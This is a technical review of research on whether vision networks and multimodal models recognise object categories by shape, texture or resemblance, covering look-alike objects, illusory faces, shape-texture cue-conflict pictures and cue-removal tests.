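Bracci and colleagues write that the networks "were not deceived by object appearance", which implies that the networks recognised the cow mug as a mug despite its shape. But a network could also group the cow mug with mugs because it did not detect the cow. A network that relies on surfaces and small parts will respond to the glaze and the handle, and the animal's overall shape will have little effect. Both explanations predict the same grouping, but only the first would be evidence that the network recognises categories.

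Some of the results show that the networks picked up some information about the animal. In both VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, each look-alike was closer to its own animal than to the other animals. The cow mug, for example, was closer to the cow than to the butterfly. The retraining experiment also supports this, because Duyck and colleagues changed only the last two layers of AlexNet, so the layers below must already have held information that distinguishes a cow mug from a plain one. That information could be quite local, since a pair of eyes or horns would be enough to tell the two mugs apart.

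Other results favour the explanation based on surfaces and parts. Bracci and colleagues found that the object pattern fitted better than the animal pattern in every layer of both networks, including the early layers, where Zeman and colleagues found very little information about category. A simple visual property that manufactured things share, such as a smooth surface, may therefore partly explain this result. Bracci and colleagues note that the mug and the cow mug have similar low-level shape and texture. In a direct comparison of pixels, the look-alikes were also closer to their matching objects than to other objects, but there was no such effect for their matching animals.

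The shape-biased AlexNet was the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. If an ordinary preference for texture kept look-alikes away from animals, a large shift towards shape should have brought them closer, but it did not. This counts against the simplest version of the second explanation. However, a network trained on Stylized ImageNet learns to do without texture, which it can do by using local shape, and a cow mug has the local shape of a mug in its handle and rim. The mug's overall outline is also partly that of an ordinary mug, so even a network that used outlines perfectly might place it with either group. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the networks recognise mugs as a category or respond to the parts that mugs usually have.

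Look-alikes that also have an animal's surface, such as furry toy dogs, would be more informative, because a network that relied on surfaces would group them with animals.

### Telling a real cat from a toy cat

The studies above measured which pictures a network represents as similar. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, had CLIP classify pictures as real or look-alike. Their dataset, RoLA ("Real or LookAlike"), has about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories: 12 kinds of animal, plus bikes, cars, houses and airplanes. About 500 pictures show the real thing, and 700 show look-alikes, including toys, statues, drawings and chance resemblances.

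The team wrote two descriptions for each category and counted the one that CLIP matched more closely to the picture as its answer. The best pair, "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat" (with the name changed for each category), gave the right answer for 81% of the pictures. Other wordings did far worse, down to 58%. Always answering "look-alike" would do equally well, since about 58% of the pictures are look-alikes.

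CLIP's internal representation turned out to separate the two groups better than its responses to these descriptions suggest. For each category *k*, the team averaged CLIP's lists of numbers for the look-alikes and subtracted the average for the real examples:

d(k) = mean(look-alikes of *k*) − mean(real examples of *k*).

To classify a picture of a cat or a toy cat, they averaged these differences over the 15 other categories. This gave a direction along which pictures become more like look-alikes. They measured how far the picture lay along this direction and answered "look-alike" if the value was above a threshold. This method was 87.8% accurate without using any descriptions. Adding the direction to the descriptions gave up to 94% accuracy, and shifting a single description in this way gave about 95%.

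Because the direction for cats came from other categories, the method must have found something that toy cats share with toy elephants and model cars. The exact percentages are less certain. Cohen and colleagues tried several thresholds and report the best, 0.22, along with the best step size (how far to shift the descriptions) for each pair of descriptions. They mention using a separate set of pictures to choose the step size for image search, but not for classification. If they chose the settings on the pictures they used for scoring, the accuracies are somewhat too high. Two tables also give different step sizes, 0.4 and 0.04, for the same pair of descriptions and the same accuracy of 89%, which is apparently a misprint.

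The image search is a better check because it used a different collection, Conceptual 12M, with a step size fixed beforehand. People judged the top five matches for each query. For the query "A photo of a [category]", the share of results showing the real thing rose from 54% to 86% after the shift. For the query describing a lookalike, the share of correct results rose from 46% to 60%.

What the direction represents is less certain. Drawings differ from photographs in obvious ways, and a statue or toy has a different surface from a living animal and often stands in a different place. The team varied colours, materials and viewpoints to make such cues less useful, but a direction from "photograph of an animal outdoors" to "picture of something manufactured" could still produce much of the result. The task also never required CLIP to identify the look-alike, and a program could tell that a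 cow mug is not a real cow without recognising it as a mug.

### Faces in objects

People often see faces in electrical sockets, wood grain and the fronts of cars, an effect called face pareidolia. They know that the socket is not a person, so pictures of these objects also separate resemblance from category. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 such pictures from the web for *Seeing Faces in Things* and marked the faces. They then tested two versions of RetinaFace, a detector trained on photographs of human faces, each with a different underlying network. They scored both by average precision, which rewards finding the marked faces and penalises false alarms.

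The detector missed most of the face-like objects, scoring 7.9% and 2.8% for the two versions. The two explanations for the cow mug also apply here. A detector of human faces should ignore a socket, but it may do so only because the socket lacks skin and other details of real faces.

The team next gave the detectors further training on different kinds of pictures:

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
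|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues report that training on animal faces closes about half of the performance gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. That is true of the ResNet-50 version, but by their figures the MobileNet version closes less than a third. Filtering the training pictures to make the detector rely less on texture helped only slightly. Training on more varied faces therefore helped more than filtering, which fits Duyck and colleagues' result with look-alike animals.

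Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used the same collection to test whether newer kinds of model respond to illusory faces at all. They asked each model to label a region as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, describing the first four as kinds of face. They gave it the region with the illusory face and three comparison pictures: a piece of background from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. The table shows how often four of the six models answered "human" for 400 faces that people had read as non-human.

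| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |

Only LLaVA-1.5 responded to the face, although without the comparison pictures Qwen2-VL would seem equally prone to mistake an object for a person. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every plain patch, and when the team asked it to describe 20 of these patches, it described a person each time. It also answered "human" when it received no picture, so the answer came from the question.

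The wording of the question also changed the results. Without the label explanations, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for only 11% of the illusory faces, and slightly more often than that for background. When told that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, the model answered "human" for nearly everything, including all the plain patches. CLIP's preference for shuffled pictures disappeared when the team used several descriptions per label and described "other" with concrete examples, such as a texture that is not a face. RoLA has no comparison pictures of this kind, so some of the differences between its descriptions may also come from the wording alone.

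### Multimodal models in 2026

The three text-generating models in the face study are small and no longer current. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent ones, including Qwen3.5-Plus, Seed-2.0-Lite and Llama 4 Scout, on 258 photographs. Each photograph contains an object such as a newspaper, but not a similar-looking object such as a magazine. When asked whether the newspaper was in the picture, the models answered correctly 97.4% of the time on average. When asked about the magazine, they were correct only 77.8% of the time, and no model reached 85%.

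Part of this drop may come from a tendency to answer "yes", which is correct for the newspaper and wrong for the magazine. The study measured the effect of resemblance better with questions that took an absent object for granted, for example by asking where it was. The models correctly pointed out that the object was not there 72.8% of the time when it was a random one, but only 43.5% of the time when it looked like something in the picture. The wording was otherwise the same, so resemblance lowered their success rate by about 29 percentage points.

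The team tested five models both with and without lengthy reasoning before answering. Reasoning lowered accuracy on the misleading questions about similar-looking objects from 60.9% to 40.2%. On the plain question about the magazine, it helped some models and slightly hurt others.

Qwen3.5-Plus, one of the tested models, also proposed the object pairs, and a related model graded the answers, although a separate grader found a similar effect of resemblance. None of the ten models is from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the only Google models are from the small, openly available Gemma 3 family. Newspapers and magazines also share much more than their looks, so confusing them is a milder error than taking a cow mug for a cow. Even so, the errors are the opposite of those researchers had expected of networks based on the human visual cortex. VGG-19 and AlexNet grouped look-alikes with what they really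 were and showed little sign of the resemblance, while these newer models often accept a resemblance as the real thing, especially when the question encourages it.

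## Pictures with the shape of one category and the texture of another

VGG-19 and AlexNet may have grouped the cow mug with other mugs because they responded to its glaze and handle and hardly to the cow's outline. How likely this is depends on what a network does when an object's shape suggests one category and its surface another. Geirhos and colleagues designed the best-known test of this, using *cue-conflict images* such as the cat with elephant skin. These images have no correct answer, since no real animal combines the two, so the test measures only which cue has more influence on the network's answer. But a network that calls the cat an elephant because of its skin has grouped it by a feature that is lost when the surface changes.

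### Shape against colour

In an earlier test, Ritter and colleagues (2017) compared shape with colour by adapting the dax experiment for convolutional networks already trained to name photographs. In each set of three unfamiliar objects, one matched the first in shape and another matched it in colour. The networks favoured the shape match. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hosseini and colleagues as evidence to the contrary.

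Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that these networks may have seemed shape-biased only because the alternative was colour. Cats and cars come in many colours, so colour is a poor guide to most ImageNet labels.

### Making the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories: five animals (bears, birds, cats, dogs and elephants), five vehicles (bicycles, cars, trucks, boats and airplanes) and six household objects (bottles, chairs, clocks, keyboards, knives and ovens). For the shapes, they collected 160 colour photographs, ten per category, each showing one object on a white background. For the textures, they collected 48 pictures, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur. Most manufactured things have no distinctive surface, so the team used pictures crowded with objects of the same kind, such as rows of bottles. They replaced any picture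 that one of the four tested networks failed to recognise.

They then combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. The method runs both source pictures through a trained convolutional network. For the cat photograph, it stores how strongly each filter responds at each position. For the elephant skin, it stores only which filters tend to respond together, whatever the position. For filters *i* and *j* it computes

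G(i,j) = Σ F(i,p) × F(j,p),

where F(i,p) is the response of filter *i* at position *p* and the sum runs over all positions. The table of these numbers, called a Gram matrix, can record that dark creases and grey patches occur together, but it does not record where. Starting from a new picture, the program adjusts the pixels step by step until the filter responses resemble the cat's and the Gram matrices resemble those of the skin. The result is a cat with wrinkled grey skin, against a background of the same wrinkled grey skin.

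The 160 photographs and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. To keep the test short enough for one session, the team made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture come from the same category and so do not conflict.

Sketches or silhouettes would have been simpler, but they look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, so a network that had learned a good deal about shape might still fail on them. Geirhos and colleagues hoped that style transfer would keep the pictures closer to ordinary photographs.

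### Testing people and networks

Ten people took the main test. In each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then at the picture for 200 milliseconds, then at a noise pattern for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, so that people relied mostly on a first pass of signals, as the networks do. Then 16 category icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and people clicked on the category they had seen. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

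The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. To reduce the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the 16 categories, the team used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific. "Tabby cat" comes under "cat", for example. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the score for a category is the average probability of its labels, and the category with the highest score counts as the network's answer. The test ignores labels outside the 16 categories. For one picture of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" and 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur. The 26.4% was not counted because the indri belongs to none of the 16 categories.

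### The shape-bias score

If n(shape) is the number of answers that match the shape and n(texture) the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n(shape) / (n(shape) + n(texture)).

The shape-bias formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and also reported how often it matched either cue. By their figures, out of every 1,000 pictures, the network gave about 141 answers that matched the shape, 517 that matched the texture and 342 that matched neither. Its shape bias is 141 / (141 + 517), or 21.4%, although it named the shape in only 14% of the pictures.

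These are the scores that Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018:

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The team found a similar preference for texture in a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also had this preference. AlexNet has the highest shape bias of the four networks in the table, although it is the oldest and least accurate. More accurate networks therefore do not necessarily rely more on shape.

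Two further groups of ten people saw the same pictures with different instructions. The group told to ignore the texture answered much as the earlier participants had. The group told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias, so people apparently find shape hard to disregard.

### Transformers, larger models and models trained with text

The scores in the table are now historical. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, Tuli and colleagues found in 2021 that vision transformers had less of a texture bias than convolutional networks. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, by Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), lists more recent scores on the same pictures:

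| | Year of the score | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 2026 | 60% |
| ViT-22B | 2023 | 87% |
| Imagen | 2023 | 99% |

Unlike the networks of 2018, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, ViT-22B and Imagen classify these pictures by shape more often than by texture. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 is an openly available CLIP model, and ViT-22B is a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Imagen generates pictures from text, and Jaini and colleagues turned it into a classifier. It classifies by shape more often than people do.

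The table cannot show what caused the change, because the models differ in size, training pictures and training task as well as in architecture. Imagen's score may also partly reflect the small pictures it works with, which are shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's pictures to that size, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91% without retraining. The models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores may not hold for the multimodal models of 2026.

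Vision-language models answer questions in words, so a user can ask them for the shape or the texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that such prompts shifted the models' shape bias without significantly affecting their accuracy. Prompts that used synonyms for "shape" or "texture" also shifted the bias to some degree. The results varied more for synonyms of "texture", perhaps because some, such as "taste" and "feeling", have little to do with vision.

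A model that can name either the shape or the texture when asked must have some information about both, so its shape bias partly reflects how it interprets the question. A classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot be asked about one or the other, so it is harder to tell whether the networks of 2018 had information about shape that they did not use.

### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, while the object takes up only part of it. In the picture of the cat with elephant skin, the skin continues to the edges, so a network that adds up evidence from every position receives far more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". To test this objection, Wolff and Wolff started with the original pictures and an ordinary ResNet-50. They painted the background white so that only the object had texture, then tried several other changes. They kept the network's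 weights the same throughout.

The last three columns below give the share of all pictures for which the answer matched the shape, the texture or neither. They are calculated from the study's two figures, the shape bias and the share of pictures for which the answer matched either cue.

| Pictures | Shape bias | Shape | Texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
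| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White, incomplete shapes removed | 72.8% | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| White, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

The white background alone turned a strong texture bias into a shape bias. The network classified images by shape three times as often as before, while the share of answers that matched neither cue stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the original score depended heavily on the background. A white background also makes the outline stand out, which may explain part of the change, since a landscape background raised the score less, but a landscape also adds distracting details.

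Wolff and Wolff shrank the object because texture fills an area, while much of the shape information lies along edges. Halving an object's height and width leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the edge length. The score rose as they expected, but mostly because the network named the texture less often. At 25% size, the network also named the shape less often than at 50%, but the score still rose slightly.

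Geirhos and colleagues had already tried pictures without texture in the background. They cut the shape of one object out of the texture of another, such as a cat shape out of elephant skin, and showed the pictures to 32 people. People still tended to classify them by shape, and the networks still tended to classify them by texture, though less strongly. Baker and colleagues also found a texture bias in networks using similar pictures.

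These results probably differ from those of Wolff and Wolff because of what the pictures show inside the outline. A cat cut out of elephant skin has no eyes and no lines where its legs meet its body, whereas a cat made by style transfer keeps some of these contours. If so, ResNet-50 tends to classify by shape when the interior contours are present and by texture when it has only the outline. That would suggest that it relies more on local than global shape, and would leave Geirhos and colleagues' main claim about global shape largely intact.

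The background also can't fully explain the difference between networks and people, since people scored 95.9% on pictures with texture all the way to the edges. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its background. If so, the original test partly measures how well a network finds the object, and a network with no preference for texture could still get a low score.

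### Matching pictures instead of naming them

Tartaglini and colleagues also changed the task, to bring it closer to the way psychologists test children. They gave the network three pictures: an anchor, a picture with the same shape as the anchor but a different texture, and a picture with the same texture but a different shape. For each picture they took the list of numbers in the second-to-last layer and compared the lists by cosine similarity,

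cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of the list treated as a vector. If the anchor was more similar to the picture with the same shape, the team counted a choice of shape, and otherwise a choice of texture. Every trial therefore counts towards the score, and 50% is chance.

The first experiment used the original cue-conflict pictures with six strengths of background texture, from full strength to plain white. With the full background, ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 2% of trials, less often than in the naming test. Every model chose the shape more often as the background faded. On plain white, ResNet-50 slightly preferred shape, while two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet and the other part of CLIP, chose it in about 70% to 80% of trials. So did a network trained on video from a camera on a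 young child's head. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using a method called DINO, chose the shape nearly every time.

Some of these scores have little to do with learning, since an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly preferred shape. In this experiment, the same-shape picture came from the same photograph as the anchor and had the object in the same place. The two outlines therefore coincided, and even a crude comparison of pixels could detect the overlap.

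In the second experiment, the team changed the size of the objects and placed them at random positions on a white background. The scores varied more, but every model still chose shape more often than texture at every size, so overlapping pixels can't fully explain the preference for shape.

The third experiment used new objects, made by filling 16 simple shapes with 16 photographed textures. Shape bias was generally lower than with the familiar categories, and some models preferred texture when the objects were large. When the objects were at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed close to chance. ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and CLIP all chose shape more often than their untrained versions, so training seems to have made them more sensitive to shape, including that of unfamiliar objects.

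Tartaglini and colleagues also used the original naming procedure on the models trained with labels and found very similar effects of the background, so these scores differ from those of 2018 mainly because of the pictures rather than the new task.

The matching task also has a weakness as a test of category recognition. Two cat outlines from different photographs did not count as the same shape, so a network could get a perfect score by recognising one particular outline again, without treating a sitting cat and a stretching cat as similar. Naming a cat-shaped patch "cat" at least requires a network to connect the outline with other cats.

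### Objects inside the texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), shows a boat combined with the texture of chairs and points out that the texture also carries colour, contours and parts of outlines. Style transfer discards the overall arrangement of the chairs but can keep pieces of their legs and backs. A network that classifies the picture as a chair may be responding to these pieces, which are local shape in the sense used here.

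This problem affects much of the test, because 11 of the 16 categories are manufactured objects, and their texture pictures often show many objects of that kind. A picture of many chairs does contain chairs, so the answer "chair" is not much of a mistake. The answer "elephant" for a picture with elephant skin is better evidence of a preference for texture, because the skin contains no elephants. Scoring skin and fur separately from crowds of objects would help show how much of the texture bias comes from local shape. Burgert and colleagues support the objection with examples but do not measure its effect on the original scores.

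Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, looked for such mixing by comparing categories. If style transfer preserved global shape, the categories that networks recognise best from silhouettes should also be those whose shape they name most often in cue-conflict pictures. Instead, the cue-conflict ranking agreed mainly with the ranking for edge drawings, which keep local contours. The ranking for textures was also related to the rankings for shape, although it should not be if the textures were pure. With only 16 categories to rank, this evidence is suggestive but not strong.

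Kim and colleagues also argue that style transfer gives no control over the balance between shape and texture. In one picture a keyboard is barely visible under elephant skin, and in another a bear can't be seen among clocks. Geirhos and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

To measure how clear each cue is to people, Kim and colleagues asked 88 volunteers to identify shapes in some pictures and textures in others. They measured the volunteers' agreement using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on the cue-conflict pictures was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

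This result casts more doubt on the human score of 95.9% than on the networks' scores. If people often cannot tell what a texture belongs to, they will answer with the shape because it is the only thing they can name, and their high shape bias would partly reflect how hard the textures are to recognise. The size of this effect is uncertain because kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, and Kim's volunteers had a different task from those in the original test.

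### Outlines on the response buttons

The icons on the response screen may also have raised the human score. Both Tartaglini and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues point out that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the typical outline of each category. Someone who had noticed both a cat's outline and an elephant's skin would find an icon that matched the outline but none that matched the skin.

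The experiment with different instructions partly addresses this objection. People who were told to name the texture still often chose the shape, so their preference for shape does not depend on how they interpreted a vague instruction. But they answered on the same kind of screen, so the icons may have influenced them too. They may also have been unable to identify many of the textures, as the low agreement in the later study suggests.

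A better check would be to show people the original pictures with written names instead of icons. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment with people, but that experiment removes one cue at a time and includes no cue-conflict pictures. The networks did not use icons, so this objection affects only the comparison with people, not the networks' scores.

### Accuracies that the ratio hides

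Even with perfect pictures, the shape-bias formula would lose information because it ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Kim and colleagues compare a model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% with one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, though the first model's answer matches neither cue in 90% of pictures. Wolff and colleagues likewise note that a model could score highly by naming the shape in a few pictures and giving nonsense answers for the rest.

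A rising score is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model has become better at recognising shapes or only that it has become worse at recognising textures. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from 50% to 25% size, their ResNet-50 named fewer shapes and far fewer pictures overall, but its shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%.

Publishing the two accuracies alongside the ratio would solve most of this problem. Kim and colleagues go further and propose a replacement test that scores shape and texture separately. Wichmann and Geirhos (the first author of the original test) also warn against judging models by their rank on any single scale.

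### Answers outside the 16 categories

The second problem with the scoring comes from reducing the network's labels to 16 categories. Suppose a network's most probable label for a picture is "rabbit", followed by "cat". The test has no rabbit category, so it discards the first answer and may record "cat". If the picture has the shape of a cat, the network gets credit for recognising the shape, although its own answer was "rabbit".

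Kim and colleagues measured how much this matters by averaging over the convolutional networks in their study that were trained on ImageNet:

| Labels allowed | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4% | 21% |
| Restricted set | 20% | 30% |

Restricting the labels makes matches with shape five times as common but raises matches with texture by less than half. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the labels and 40% with the restricted set, though averaging the networks' individual scores could give somewhat different figures. With all the labels, three-quarters of the answers match neither cue, so for most of the pictures the test doesn't show which cue the network prefers.

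Restricting the networks' answers to the 16 categories makes the comparison with people fairer, because people had to choose from the same categories and could not have answered "rabbit" either. On the full list, a network can also lose credit for an answer that is nearly right, such as a closely related animal outside the 16 categories. However, the full list is the relevant one for claims about what a network would answer in normal use, and on that list these networks hardly ever named the shape.

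The result also depends on how the probabilities for individual labels are combined into categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred labels for dogs but only a few for most other categories. Suppose the probabilities in each category are averaged. If a network gives 90% to one breed and almost nothing to the others, the average for "dog" is below 1%, so "elephant", which has two labels, wins with a total probability of just 2%. Burgert and colleagues add up the probabilities in their own test. This avoids the problem but favours categories with many labels, because many small probabilities can amount to a large total.

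## Pictures with shape, texture or colour removed

Researchers can test how well a network does without a cue by removing it from a picture and putting nothing in its place. A cue-conflict picture instead shows which of two cues has more influence on the network's answer. A black silhouette of a cat has no fur or colour, and a photograph cut into shuffled squares has no outline. These pictures still have a correct answer, so researchers can measure accuracy instead of preference. A network that groups animals by kind should still recognise the cat when any one cue is removed, but a network that passes this test may only be using one of the remaining cues.

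### Silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines

In 2018 Baker and colleagues tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on pictures from the internet in which objects lacked their usual surface. People named the objects easily. The table shows how many objects the networks named correctly by shape, counting either the most probable label alone or any of the five most probable.

| Pictures | Total | VGG-19, first choice | VGG-19, top five | AlexNet, top five |
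|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 | not tested |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

The filled silhouettes, such as an airplane covered in otter fur, are a simpler kind of cue-conflict picture. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape in 5 of them, the texture in 4 and neither in 31. For the airplane, its first choice was "hatchet". The label for the shape was among its top five for 7 of 20 manufactured objects but only 1 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest several reasons for this difference. A sofa can have any fabric while a leopard's coat hardly varies, so training may teach a network to ignore the surface of sofas but not of leopards. Animals also change their outline as they move, and manufactured objects may have more distinctive small contours.

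The glass figurines have a texture, glass, which seems to have misled the networks. VGG-19's top five labels for a glass peacock included "water jug" and "pitcher". For a glass grand piano, it ranked the correct label second, after "radio telescope", but it failed on five other glass pianos of very similar shape, so some detail of the first picture probably helped.

The networks did no better with outlines, even though outlines have no misleading surface. "Envelope" was among VGG-19's top two answers for 14 of the 40 outlines, perhaps because envelopes in the training photographs are also white with thin black marks. Other answers, such as "hook" and "safety pin", suggest that the network treated the line itself as the object. People see a closed line as the edge of something solid, but nothing in these networks explicitly separates an object from its background.

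VGG-19 recognised a substantial share of only the silhouettes. Kubilius and colleagues had earlier found about 40% accuracy on silhouettes, but the result depended heavily on colour. The network correctly named only 7 of 40 white silhouettes on black and 9 of 40 red ones on white. Colouring the cannon red brought "fire engine" into its top five answers. When Baker and colleagues drew only the outlines of the same 40 silhouettes, it named 3. All these versions have the same contour, so a lack of information about shape can't fully explain the network's failures. It may also have failed because it had seen few pictures of this kind in training, a problem that affects every test in which researchers remove a cue.

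In a final experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape but kept the local features. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for ordinary shapes. When only the local contours were altered, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks used relations between nearby edges and had no access to global shape. This is good evidence about AlexNet and VGG-19, but both networks are now more than ten years old.

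### Naming photographs from small squares

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets (2019) remove global shape inside the network instead of in the picture, by adding up evidence from separate small squares. Kim and colleagues report that a BagNet's first choice on ImageNet is correct 46% of the time with squares of 9 by 9 pixels, 59% with 17 by 17 and 64% with 33 by 33. On the same measure, AlexNet reaches 57% and an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76%.

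A BagNet limited to 17-pixel squares is slightly more accurate than AlexNet, which can relate distant parts of a picture. The 12-point gap in accuracy between the best BagNet and ResNet-50 may come partly from ResNet-50's use of relations between distant regions.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference between cues from its reliance on each. A texture may win in a cue-conflict picture only because it is conspicuous, even if the network could name ordinary photographs without it. To measure reliance, they weaken one cue in a photograph and compute

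relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered pictures / accuracy on the originals.

They altered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in four ways. To disrupt global shape, they cut a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt local shape too, they used a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths a cat's fur but keeps the edge between a dark cat and a pale wall, because the colours on either side are too different to blend. To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

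The test used 50 photographs for each of the 16 categories from the cue-conflict test. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from a list of written category names or clicked "not clear". Twelve networks classified the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as correct only if the labels belonging to the right category had a combined probability above 50%. The table shows the relative accuracy for people and three of the networks, with accuracy on the original photographs in the last column.

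| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Smoothing | Greyscale | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.4% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

Fine shuffling did the most damage in every row. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the large difference between them must come from training. The standard version was trained on photographs altered only by cropping and mirroring. The modern one was trained for longer, on photographs that were sometimes blended together, had parts erased or had a piece of another photograph pasted in.

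The modern network's training may have prepared it for broken-up objects. Burgert and colleagues accept that such similarities between training and test could affect the results. The network may therefore have learned to handle interruptions in a picture without becoming less reliant on local shape in ordinary photographs.

Modern training did not help every convolutional network. EfficientNet kept only 24% of its accuracy under fine shuffling and MobileNetV3 22%, while ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. Transformers as a group were not clearly different from convolutional networks. ViT kept 64%, close to the modern ResNet-50, while Swin kept 71% and DeiT 73%. CLIP came closest to people overall, and the team suggests that training with text may be the reason. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of text from that of more varied photographs.

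The 50% threshold also affects the comparison with people. When the team instead counted the most probable answer, whatever its probability, the best convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 75% under fine shuffling, which nearly closed its gap with people. The standard ResNet-50 kept 36%, so it has difficulty under either rule.

Shuffling also creates lines where the squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied the lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact photograph. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the lines alone and 7% with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% and 35%. The lines alone therefore can't explain the results, but they substantially lowered the standard network's accuracy. The team doesn't report this control for the 6 by 6 grid, so it is unclear how much of the fall to 28% comes from the lines.

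### Medical and satellite pictures

Burgert and colleagues then tested whether this pattern holds for other kinds of picture. They used a ResNet-50 throughout, training it separately on five medical and five satellite collections and also testing it on five collections of ordinary photographs.

Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most medical collections. This makes sense for pictures such as stained tissue, where colour can be part of the diagnosis. The exception was a collection of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing moderately reduced accuracy on tissue and blood cells but had little effect on retinas and skin. Shuffling usually reduced accuracy less than it did for ordinary photographs. The retina results are the least informative because the network classified only 58% of the original retina pictures correctly.

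In all five satellite collections, smoothing lowered accuracy substantially, and greyscale also had a clear effect. Many of the labels describe areas of land, such as fields or residential districts, which differ more in surface pattern than in outline. When the team started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, smoothing and greyscale did up to 20% less damage, and shuffling did up to 7% more. The earlier training on photographs of objects thus still influenced which cues the network used.

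These results make it unlikely that a strong reliance on one cue is built into ResNet-50. They also show that relying on texture is not always a mistake. The pattern of crops is part of what makes an area a field, although a cat does not need fur to be a cat. A test of whether a network recognises a category therefore has to account for which properties can vary within that category.

### How far the results contradict the texture bias

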